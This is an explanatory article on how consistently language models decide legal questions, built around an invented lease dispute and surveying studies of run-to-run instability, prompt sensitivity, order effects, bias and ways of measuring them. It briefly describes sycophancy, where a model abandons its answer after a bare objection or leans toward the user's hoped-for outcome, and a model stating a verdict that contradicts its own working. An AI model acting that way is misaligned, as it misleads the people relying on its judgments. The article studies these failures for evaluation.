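# Consistency, Prompt Sensitivity and Hidden Bias in Language-Model Legal Judgments

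## What is a consistent legal judgment, and how does a language model reach one?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Lawyers already use such models for research and drafting. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) points to proposals for models to go further, by helping a judge decide a case or by resolving the dispute themselves. Those uses raise the question of consistency, which is whether a model reaches the same conclusion when it gets the same legal question twice, and whether it still reaches that conclusion when the question changes in a legally irrelevant way.

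In an invented dispute, Rivera rents a flat from Holt under a lease that lets Holt end the tenancy if the tenant "carries on a business" there. Rivera teaches piano in the flat to six paying pupils a week. Holt has told Rivera to leave, and Rivera refuses. Holt's best argument is that regular lessons for a fee are a business, however small. Rivera's is that a few lessons at home are a pastime that happens to bring in money. Someone pastes the facts and both arguments into a language model, which answers that Holt should win. When the same person pastes the same text into a new conversation, the model answers that Rivera should win.

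### Why the law values consistency

Nobody can tell from those two answers alone which is right. Rivera still has grounds to object, because the tenancy now depends on which run happened to count. The objection rests on an old maxim that courts should treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* ties this maxim to equality. If two people are in legally indistinguishable positions and one fares worse, the law has not treated them as equals.

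If the first decision was a mistake, the first litigant was undeservedly lucky, and equality gives no reason to repeat the mistake for the second. The argument from equality is strongest where the law allowed more than one outcome. In that case the first court made no error in choosing one, and the next party in the same position can fairly ask for the same outcome.

People also need to know in advance how the law will treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces this concern from John Locke, who objected to rulers who improvise their decrees, to Friedrich Hayek, who wanted rules that let people "foresee with fair certainty" how the authorities would use their powers. The legal theorist Lon Fuller's eight requirements for governing by rules include a related one, that officials' actions match the rules they have announced. Rivera, for example, would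 have wanted to know about the lessons before buying the piano. If the decision-maker finds for Holt in 14 runs out of 20, a lawyer can give Rivera only the odds of each outcome.

Justifying consistency by the expectations that past decisions create would be circular, because a past decision creates a legitimate expectation only if there was already some reason to follow it. The encyclopedia's entry on precedent gives a stronger argument based on replicability, which means that an informed outsider who knows the legal materials and the accepted ways of reasoning should be able to estimate how a case will be decided. Courts partly achieve this by following their own earlier decisions. A model answering a new request has no record of its last answer unless someone supplies one, so any consistency has to come from the model and the text it is given.

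### What should change a verdict, and what should not

*On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* observes that the maxim "treat like cases alike" gives little guidance until someone specifies which similarities count. No two disputes are identical, and lawyers can argue for years over how broadly to read a ruling. The entry on precedent gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and won against the manufacturer. The ruling might cover drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can cause injury if made carelessly.

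Researchers who test language models can avoid most of this. They make a *legally irrelevant change*, one that no plausible reading of the law would treat as relevant, and check whether the model reaches a different conclusion. These changes fall into five main kinds.

| Change | In Rivera's case | Name of the effect if the verdict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The same text goes in again | Run-to-run instability |
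| Paraphrase | "Did Rivera breach the lease?" becomes "Was Rivera in breach of the lease?" | Prompt sensitivity |
| Reversed order | Rivera's argument comes before Holt's | Order effect; position bias if the model steadily prefers whichever side comes first, or last |
| Swapped name | Rivera becomes Kowalski | Bias, if the shift runs in one direction |
| User's preference | The person asking mentions hoping that Holt wins | Sycophancy; capitulation if the model gives up its answer after a bare objection |

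In *The Rule of Law and Equality*, Gowder defends a conception of the rule of law that applies to the swapped name. It requires that public rules draw no irrelevant distinctions between the people subject to them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reversing the order as a minor and "legally non-significant" change, and few lawyers would disagree.

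The categories overlap a little. A paraphrase that replaced "carries on a business" with "earns money" would change the question, and a new name might reveal that the landlord is a public housing authority, to which other statutes apply. Repeating the prompt unchanged has to come first, because without that test nobody can interpret the others. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label contract terms. One model, Jev, for example, changed 4 of 90 labels when the researchers altered how they requested the output, but it also changed 4 of 90 when they altered nothing.

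Other changes, most commonly new facts, may rightly alter the outcome. In the encyclopedia's example, a court rules that someone who received trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must give it back. A later court may let a recipient keep such property if she had relied on the gift to her own disadvantage. Lawyers call this distinguishing. The later ruling must keep the factors on which the earlier one rested and must still support the earlier result. So if Holt had known about the lessons when signing the lease and had not objected, a different verdict for Rivera would not be inconsistent. New law may also rightly alter the outcome, whether it is a statute protecting home teaching or a higher court's decision to overrule an old case.

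A better argument can also justify a change of mind, though these cases are harder to judge. Suppose Rivera's lawyer notices that clause 9 of the lease allows "musical instruction". A decision-maker would be at fault for ignoring it. Now suppose the lawyer only restates the old points in smoother prose. If the verdict changes even though the merits haven't, the model has shown *persuadability*, meaning that its decision depends on which advocate wrote the arguments. The same distinction applies to conversations with users. The model should respond to "Look at clause 9" on the merits, but "I think you're wrong" gives it nothing new to weigh.

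### Consistency, accuracy, absence of bias and confidence

A consistent model reaches the same conclusion whenever nothing relevant has changed. When the same prompt is repeated exactly, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure consistency as *stability*, the share of runs that return the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party, stability is 70%. Accuracy is agreement with the correct answer, where there is one. Bias is a systematic shift of outcomes in one direction, tied to an identifiable feature such as being a tenant. Variation with no consistent direction is *noise*. Confidence is how certain a model is that a single answer is correct, not how much its answers vary across runs.

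Each of these can occur alone. Suppose the highest court in Rivera's jurisdiction has held that regular paid lessons are a business, which makes Holt the correct answer.

- One model finds for Rivera in 20 runs out of 20, because it finds for the tenant in every lease dispute, and it puts its own chance of being right at 55%. It is perfectly consistent and has none of the other properties.
- Another gets 85% of lease disputes right. Its verdicts on some of them vary from run to run, nearly all its errors hurt tenants, and it attaches a disclaimer of uncertainty to everything.
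- A coin has no bias toward landlord or tenant, and that is all it has. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge, James Shull, who settled a difficult custody case by tossing one; the state's Supreme Court removed Shull from the bench.
- A last model declares itself 95% sure that Holt wins, then 95% sure that Rivera does. Over many disputes it is wrong more often than right, mostly at the expense of tenants.

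A model that repeats the same wrong label every time scores well on consistency, so *Same Scores, Different Decisions* recommends counting repeated errors separately from answers that are correct every time. Instability can also correct errors. When the researchers changed how they requested the output, a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, changed 15 of its 90 labels, and nine of those changes were corrections.

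*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) similarly measures inconsistency but not the direction of bias. It gave five recent models ten moral scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in a person's demographic group, and scored how often one version drew a different verdict from the others. The score does not show whether the harsher verdicts fell on marginalised or majority groups.

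### From text to verdict

A model receives Rivera's case as a string of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It then estimates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far (Mik 2024, *Caveat Lector*). Mik's description of this mechanism, written for lawyers, is still accurate, though Mik's low opinion of what such models can do is out of date. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Picking the token is called *sampling*, and this step is designed to involve chance.

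A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. If only two words are in the running, with scores h for "Holt" and r for "Rivera", then

P(Holt) = exp(h/T) / (exp(h/T) + exp(r/T)).

If Holt scores 2.0 and the alternative scores 1.6, Holt has a 60% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the answer should be fully repeatable.

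In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size varies with the load and can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rivera's verdict may therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people were using the service at that moment. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one ranks higher.

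Most models now write out their reasoning before giving a legal verdict, so a single token rarely settles the verdict directly. Each sentence of that reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so an early "the lessons are regular and paid" makes a verdict for Holt more likely, and an early "the lessons are modest in scale" makes one for Rivera more likely. By the time the model names a winner, what it has already written may make the choice nearly certain. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how they weighed the arguments or interests. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which are no longer current, but the mechanism is general.

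How much reasoning a model writes depends on its training. A *base model* has learned only to continue text, so if it receives Rivera's case, it may continue with a second exam question. An *instruction-tuned* model answers because it has also been trained on requests and good responses. Instruction tuning alone does not make the answers steady. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether given wording covered a situation, and tested both versions of Llama-70B, a model from before 2025. Adding a negation to the question shifted the rate of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the base version and 46 in the instruction-tuned one.

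A *reasoning model* has been trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra steps give it more chances to catch mistakes, but also more points at which its reasoning can diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the rounding problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. The thinking-mode experiment had mixed results. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts across demographic versions in one scenario out of ten instead of three. But it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each gave inconsistent verdicts on one of ten paraphrase pairs, when both had been consistent on all ten without reasoning. Ten items are too few to establish whether reasoning makes verdicts more consistent.

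Users of current models have less control over these settings than the older experiments assumed. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that the model's written thinking is always on and that an "effort" control sets its depth. The default is medium, where the previous model's was high, so a law firm that relies on the default lowers the effort setting when it upgrades.

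### Easy cases and hard cases

If Rivera had knocked out a wall and opened a bakery, it would clearly have been a business. Other cases are less clear, and H.L.A. Hart explained the difference with a classic example, an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the debate that followed. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that anyone could say whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Rivera's lease would raise the same problem for a tenant who writes novels for a living at the kitchen table. That may well be a business, but if the clause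 exists to keep customers out of the stairwell, it is hard to see why it should apply.

For testing purposes, a *hard case* is a legal question on which competent lawyers disagree. Whether such questions still have a single right answer is a separate dispute. The boundary between easy and hard cases is not sharp, and Crowe argues in *Not-So-Easy Cases* for a middle category, which may include the piano lessons. Researchers usually identify hard cases by looking for a split court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, for example, drew their questions from US federal appeals in which one judge on the panel dissented.

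A sample of split appeals reveals little about everyday law. Hart complained that the legal realists, an earlier school that stressed how uncertain law is, studied difficult appeals and took them for the whole of law. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, had already conceded the point, comparing litigated cases to "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in relation to normal life. It is unclear how common hard cases are. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) reports that judges tend to call only a small minority of their cases hard, while economic models predict that most cases reaching trial will be hard, because parties to an easy case should settle first. Dissent rates do not resolve the matter either. So we cannot infer a language model's instability on ordinary leases from its instability on split appeals.

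Verdicts are likely to vary most on hard cases, where the competing tokens are closest to a tie. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moral verdicts varied between identical runs on scenarios open to several plausible judgments. Small changes to the text flipped the verdict on these same scenarios, but not on those where the model strongly favored one verdict.

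A question can be difficult for a model without being a hard case in the lawyer's sense. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 closed questions. All 15 answered 95 of them correctly, and the models split on 205. One question that every model failed was a hard case, about the contested doctrine of when criminal law begins to protect life. Models also tended to miss questions whose correct option was "none of the above", and questions that depended on a Constitutional Court ruling too recent for their training data, which a lawyer with access to the ruling would have found easy.

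## How is the consistency of legal answers measured?

The simplest measure is *stability*, the share of runs that give the most common answer. If Holt wins in 14 of 20 runs, stability is 70%. With two possible winners, stability cannot fall below 50%, so 70% is closer to an even split than to full agreement.

The figure is only an estimate, since 14 runs out of 20 are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a long-run share for Holt of anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The stability score also doesn't show which party won more often, because a model that found for Rivera 14 times would get the same score.

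### Other ways to score the same answers

The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which a given change to the input, such as a paraphrase, reverses the conclusion. Some researchers also use the term for repeated runs of the same input, but they compute it in different ways. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, calculates the share of all pairs of runs that disagree. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, and with 14 Holt verdicts and 6 Rivera verdicts, 14 × 6 = 84 of those pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 44%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) instead uses the share of runs that differ from the most common answer, which here is 6 of 20, or 30%. Anyone comparing published flip rates therefore has to check the definitions first.

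A flip rate averaged over many questions hides where the flips occur. Ayyagari reports how many questions ever produce a changed verdict, and separately how often runs disagree on those questions. In a pilot at temperature 0, two models repeatedly judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Verdicts changed on about 21% of items for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on the items where each model's verdicts changed, pairs of runs disagreed slightly more often for Haiku (38%) than for Gemini (33%). Someone with a hard case cares about how often runs disagree on similar cases, and the overall average understates this because it includes questions whose verdicts never change. A flip rate also doesn't separate noise from bias, because it counts twenty flips that all favor landlords the same as ten in each direction.

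*Entropy* measures how widely the answers spread. If answer *i* has share pᵢ of the runs, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 bit when two answers tie.

| Holt–Rivera split in 20 runs | Stability | Pairs of runs that disagree | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 19–1 | 95% | 10% | 0.29 |
| 14–6 | 70% | 44% | 0.88 |
| 10–10 | 50% | 53% | 1 |

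With only two possible winners, entropy adds no information beyond stability. It becomes useful when a model can choose among several charges or remedies. If one answer takes 70% of the runs, stability is 70%, but entropy is 0.88 bits when one other answer takes the rest and 1.36 bits when three others share it equally. Entropy ignores the distance between answers. A model that splits its runs evenly between 12 and 13 months in prison has the same entropy as one that splits them evenly between 12 months and 12 years.

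None of these measures allows for agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose a model finds for the landlord in 95% of its answers, and two runs over the same set of leases agree 92% of the time. Two runs that ignored the leases and merely kept those proportions would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* rescales the observed agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

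κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 ≈ 0.16.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more runs. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), models applied written rules to Korean support dialogues, and Fleiss' kappa over three identical requests ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same runs can look much more or less consistent depending on the statistic used. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran a set of judgments about persuasion three times. For one model, MiniMax-M2.5, pairs of runs agreed on at least 71% of items, all three runs agreed on 58.5%, and kappa was 0.438.

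Kappa can also be misleading when most of the correct answers are the same. If 95% of the leases favor the landlord, a model that answers sensibly will have high chance agreement, so a few inconsistent answers will lower its kappa considerably. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports kappa beside every raw agreement figure, which is a sensible compromise.

### What twenty runs can miss

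Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of 20 runs names a different winner. This criterion is strict about what it finds, but it can easily find nothing. Suppose the model gives the minority answer 5% of the time and the runs are independent. The probability that all 20 runs miss it is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time, more than a third of such questions would look stable in 20 runs. An agency that decided 10,000 cases at that rate would give about 500 people the minority answer. Twenty identical answers show, with 95% confidence, only that any minority answer appears no more than about 14% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that appears 5% of the time, and 299 runs for one that appears 1% of the time.

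The number of questions labeled unstable therefore depends on how many times the tester runs each question. If a model gives a minority answer 5% of the time on each of 500 questions, five runs per question would expose about 113 of them as unstable, and 20 runs would expose about 321. For this reason, Ayyagari warns that the share of items whose answer ever changes is comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. The expected share of pairs of runs that disagree does not depend on the number of runs, and in this example it is 9.5% with either five or 20.

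Ayyagari's proposed minimum of five repeats is reasonable for an average over hundreds of questions, where errors on single questions largely cancel. Five repeats are far too few to certify the answer to one dispute, because an answer that the model gives 5% of the time would be absent from all five runs 77% of the time.

These calculations assume independent runs. If the service stores an answer and returns it when it receives the same text again, the repeats are copies. Ayyagari did not guard against this, so treats the measured rates as a lower bound, and suggests adding a unique, meaningless string to each prompt as an easy fix. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of nine models by researchers at Meta, included such a test. It repeated each prompt ten times unchanged and ten more times with a different 64-character random string attached.

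### The noise floor

Now suppose a tester rewords the question about Rivera's lease and the verdict changes. The new wording may have caused the change, or the model may simply have given its minority answer. To tell how often chance alone would do this, let p be the probability of the usual answer. Two runs of the same prompt disagree if the first gives the usual answer and the second does not, with probability p(1−p), or the other way round, with the same probability. In total,

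P(disagree) = 2p(1−p).

A model that gives its usual answer nine times out of ten (p = 0.9) will appear to "flip" on 18% of paraphrases even if the paraphrasing has no effect. A flip rate under rewording is evidence of prompt sensitivity only to the extent that it exceeds this *noise floor*.

Testers should measure the floor directly, because they can't calculate it from the average p when p varies between questions. If half the questions have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8, the average p is 0.9, but the floor is 16%, not the 18% that average would give. Testers can measure the floor with a *repeat-only control*, in which they send the original prompt again unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues based their score on this control. They sent 880 items to 25 models under two wordings and repeated prompts unchanged, then subtracted each model's agreement with itself on identical text from its agreement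 across wordings.

The subtraction can mislead when a model is noisy, because a model with low agreement on identical prompts has less agreement to lose when the wording changes. On one non-legal task, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku's ratings agreed 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% across wordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, although its ratings were less consistent on both measures. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret any result where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%.

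If Holt wins with probability p under the original wording and q under the new one, one run of each will disagree with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). Subtracting the average of the two wordings' noise floors (how often two runs of the same wording disagree) leaves exactly (p−q)². So if rewording cuts Holt's chances from 90% to 60%, a large effect for the parties, disagreement rises only 9 points above the average floor. A tester who repeated only the noisier wording would find a floor of 48% but only 42% disagreement between wordings, and might conclude that rewording makes the model more consistent. It is better to run both versions many times and compare Holt's share of the wins directly.

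Controls can also strengthen a finding. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) asked two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for forecasts using several paraphrases of each question. As a control, it also repeated the identical question four times, which showed that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the large inconsistencies.

### Paired tests and the model that always says yes

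In a *paired counterfactual test*, the tester changes one feature of a case and compares the two verdicts. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests for judicial bias, sends each version as a separate query so that the model cannot compare them. Most such tests change a legally irrelevant feature, so ideally the verdict should never change.

A model can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the case. One that always answers "yes" has 100% stability, zero entropy and no flips under any paraphrase. *Prompting from the bench* found examples among older, small models. Asked whether an insurance policy covered a loss, three of 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority of human respondents 61% of the time. Kappa does not reveal the problem, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes 0/0.

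Testers can check consistency by reversing the question. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the loss covered?" and "Is the loss not covered?", it has contradicted itself. A consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so the tester must compare the conclusions rather than the words. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one template had its polarity reversed by mistake, which made every model look less consistent than it was.

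Reversal would not catch a model that finds the loss covered however the question is put. Catching it requires changes that *should* alter the verdict. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests Chinese criminal cases with both irrelevant changes, such as a paraphrase, and material ones, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one. *Invariance* is the share of irrelevant changes that leave the output unchanged, and *change alignment* is the share of material changes that alter it. A model that always answers "covered" scores 100% on invariance and 0% on change alignment, while a coin flip scores 50% on both. The two scores of any model that ignores the facts sum to 100% on average, so only a sum well above that shows that the answers depend on the facts.

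Change alignment gives credit for any change, including a change to the wrong statute, so Chen and colleagues also score whether the new answer is correct. Models can do much better on tests where the answer should stay the same than on tests where it should change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven models as graders of text. The models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, but reacted to only 31.9% of edits that should have. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of them, missed more than two in five of the edits that should have mattered.

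### Reversing the order

To test for an order effect, the tester presents Holt's argument first in one run and Rivera's first in another. The order should be reversed everywhere in the prompt, including in a final question such as whether "Holt or Rivera" should win. Otherwise, a preference for the first argument and a preference for the first name could mask each other.

Four results are possible: Holt wins both times, Rivera wins both times, the side presented first wins both times, or the side presented last does. In the first two, the order made no difference. The last two can come from position bias, but also from chance. If Holt wins 90% of the time in either order, the first-presented side will win both runs 9% of the time and the last-presented side another 9%, which together make up the 18% noise floor. Position bias therefore shows up as an imbalance between these two results, not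 in the total number of changed verdicts.

Tests that use only one order can give misleading results. The withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct candidate first, and most models got a perfect consistency score because of that layout. The rebuilt version presents each pair in both orders, so a model that always picks the first candidate is right exactly half the time. Measuring the advocates' skill requires a different design. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* assigns advocates to sides at random and measures how far each advocate's win rate departs from 50%.

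### Logical checks that need no right answer

A hard case may have no agreed answer to test against. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, and *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) works around it by comparing similar taxpayers. A tester may not know one person's correct tax but can know how it should differ for a slightly different person. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) links this method to precedent, since courts also justify a result by comparing cases.

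In Rivera's dispute, a model that finds six pupils a week enough to make a business cannot consistently say that 60 are too few. We can identify this inconsistency without knowing whether six is enough. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* ran this kind of test on bail decisions. It gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each in which the record was clearly better or worse. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, which is inconsistent whatever the right decision was. In one example, adding a crime to the record changed the decision from refusing bail to granting it. The 5% is not the failure rate of a single comparison, because each suspect had several altered records and so several chances to reveal an error. The model is also long obsolete.

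Consistency can be checked more precisely when a case depends on a deadline. *Time as Structure* (2026) took seven rulings on whether British employment claims were filed in time, and moved the date that started the time limit one day at a time across a 61-day window. A system that follows the statute should change its verdict exactly once per case, or seven times in all. One small model changed its verdict 68 times, and another 117 times.

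In the same work, GPT-5.4 also answered six linked questions about each case, in separate requests. For example, the number of days late must equal the filing date minus the deadline. Its answers contradicted each other in four of the seven cases. When it answered all six questions in one request, the contradictions disappeared, but the number of correct verdicts fell from five to four. Seven cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

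Newer models still fail some purely logical checks. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 families of equivalent questions, but on only half of the families with nested negations. This weakness matters in law because statutes often contain exceptions to exceptions.

These checks are valid only if the legal relation they assume is correct. Other things equal, teaching more pupils makes an activity more likely to count as a business. But a longer criminal record might move a defendant into a diversion program with its own release rules, so it may not make release less likely. A lawyer should approve each relation before anyone counts violations of it.

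### Scoring the verdict or the reasons

So far, runs have counted as consistent if they name the same winner. But one run might find for Holt because the lessons are regular and paid, and another because pupils disturb the neighbors. An outcome-only score treats these runs as identical, even though their reasons would support opposite results for a later tenant who writes novels at the kitchen table, since a novelist works regularly for pay but disturbs nobody.

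Scores that include reasoning tend to be lower, since there is more to disagree about. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from court judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with identical inputs. A tax-law expert then matched the two sets of results. The F1 score, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total in both lists, was 78.3% for the issues and, within the matching issues, 73.2% for the legal sources cited. A legal opinion depends on both issues and sources, although extracting them is different from deciding a case.

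A system can also reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning. *Time as Structure* tested a system in which a model extracted the dates and ordinary software computed the deadline. Of its 14 answers, 12 had the right verdict, but only nine of those 12 also had the right number of days. In the other three, the margin was large enough that the error didn't change the verdict. When GPT-5.4 did the whole task itself, it stated a verdict that contradicted its correct working in two of seven cases.

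To compare reasons, someone must decide when two explanations are the same. If another model decides, its own inconsistency affects the score. The practical solution is to report the consistency of answers and the consistency of reasons separately. Chen and colleagues do something similar by comparing verdicts, applicable statutes and sentences.

### A minimal test protocol

1. Record the exact model version and settings. Make the model put its verdict in a fixed field, because free text can distort the count: in one of Ayyagari's pilots about 24% of one model's responses contained no readable verdict. Log refusals separately.
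2. Include easy and hard questions, and balance the expected answers so that a constant "yes" or "Holt" gains nothing.
3. Run each original prompt 20 times, with a random string to prevent stored answers. Use at least 59 runs if the claim is about one particular dispute.
4. Run each irrelevant change 20 times too, including a complete reversal of order. Compare each side's share of wins, and report any flip rate next to the noise floor.
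5. Add at least one change per question that should alter the verdict, and one logical check that a lawyer has approved. With a paraphrase and a reversal, 100 questions then require at least 10,000 runs.
6. Publish the results for each question, with stability, kappa and, where a right answer exists, accuracy. Have a lawyer compare the reasons in a sample of runs that reached the same verdict.
7. Calculate the margin of error from the number of separate cases. The date test in *Time as Structure* produced 427 versions, but they came from seven cases, and its statistical analysis treats them as seven.

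## Does a model answer the same legal question the same way twice?

A model often gives different answers when asked the same hard legal question twice. The main evidence comes from a paper that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme circulated in January 2025. Newer work cites it as 2026, the year the conference proceedings came out. The models they tested are now outdated, but nobody seems to have published a full rerun on newer ones.

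### Five hundred split appeals

US federal appeals usually go to panels of three judges, who sometimes split two to one. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 of these two-to-one decisions from roughly 13,000 since 1950 that met their criteria. They left out very short opinions, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which would not fit into a short summary. They also left out disputes under state law, because each of the 50 states has its own laws.

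The models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training, so the researchers disguised the cases by having OpenAI's o1 model summarize each one with new names for the people and organizations. Each summary has three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The researchers told o1 to make the two sides equally strong and to give no hint of who had won. The finished question averages about 665 words and asks the model being tested to think step by step and decide which party should prevail.

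Each model received each question 20 times at temperature 0, and the other available settings were also chosen to reduce randomness. GPT-4o had a fixed seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Gemini was limited to the highest-scoring token at each step. Because the answers were long, a second request asked the model to name the winner.

| Model | Temperature | Questions with both verdicts | Runs that agreed with the court |
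|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |
| o1 | 1 | 14 of 50 (28%) | not reported |

Gemini was the least stable of the three models, even though its settings removed randomness from the choice of words. If Google's service applied those settings as documented, the token scores themselves must have varied between runs.

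On most of these questions, the models gave one answer more often than the other. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the questions had stability just under 100%, meaning the model named the other party in only one or two of 20 runs. A majority vote over several runs would nearly always return the usual answer to such a question. But a rare answer can easily fail to appear in 20 runs, so a longer test would probably have found more unstable questions for both models. Claude 3.5 had far fewer unstable questions, and their stability did not cluster near 100%. It often gave the less common verdict in more than one or two runs.

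The researchers tested o1 separately because OpenAI fixed its temperature at 1, which lets chance affect every word. To save money, they used only 50 questions, drawn from across the range of GPT-4o's stability scores. o1's instability rate was 28%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap that large would appear only about 4% of the time, so o1 was probably more stable despite its higher temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that o1's longer reasoning may make its outcomes more consistent, though they could not test this on a closed model. Temperature is a poor guide to how stable a verdict will be, because a model can phrase its analysis differently every time and still pick the same winner.

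The three models agreed with the courts about half the time, which is close to chance. The published margins of error are about one percentage point, but they treat each model's 10,000 answers as independent when they come from only 500 cases. Counting cases instead widens the margin to about four points, so none of the models clearly did better or worse than chance. This is a weak criticism of the models, since the judges themselves disagreed.

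The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. Similar training may explain this. Or the summaries may have made some questions look more one-sided than they did to the court, which had the full record and the lawyers' briefs.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* comes closest to a rerun. Its 15 cases included five of these, and its models, mostly from 2025, repeated their most common verdict in 71% to 97% of trials when they saw no arguments. Newer models also vary on more routine work. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, pairs of identical requests to Gemini-3.5-Flash produced different contract labels in 6 of 90 comparisons under one output format and 9 of 90 under another. These rates are not comparable with Gemini 1.5's 50.4%, which counts every question where at least one of 20 runs differed, but they do show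 that the problem persists in models newer than those Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested.

### Twelve thousand runs

A second study used fewer tasks and many more repeats. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025), a summary in the National Law Review by the researcher who ran the study, covers about 12,000 tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The full paper is probably Or Cohen-Sasson's *Stochastic Justice* (2025), whose subtitle, *Legal Inconsistency by Human and AI*, matches the comparison in the summary. Kristina Niedringhaus recommends that paper in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The University of Miami's *A pioneer on the AI legal frontier* (2026) describes Cohen-Sasson as its law school's first law and technology fellow.

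The study ran each task 1,000 times, with settings meant to make the output as consistent as possible. The ranges below run from the least consistent model to the most consistent. "Complex" tasks had more parts, and longer ones, than "simple" tasks.

| Type of task | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam | 97–100% | 97–100% |
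| Analysis: applying legal principles to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Research: finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | below 26% |

Two answers counted as consistent only if the reasoning and the outcome both matched, so a score of 61% does not necessarily mean that the model named a different winner in 39% of runs. A model could find for Holt in all 1,000 runs and still score badly because its reasons varied. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted only the winner, so their figures measure something different. Comparing a 17% model with a 61% model is still informative, because the same standard applied to both.

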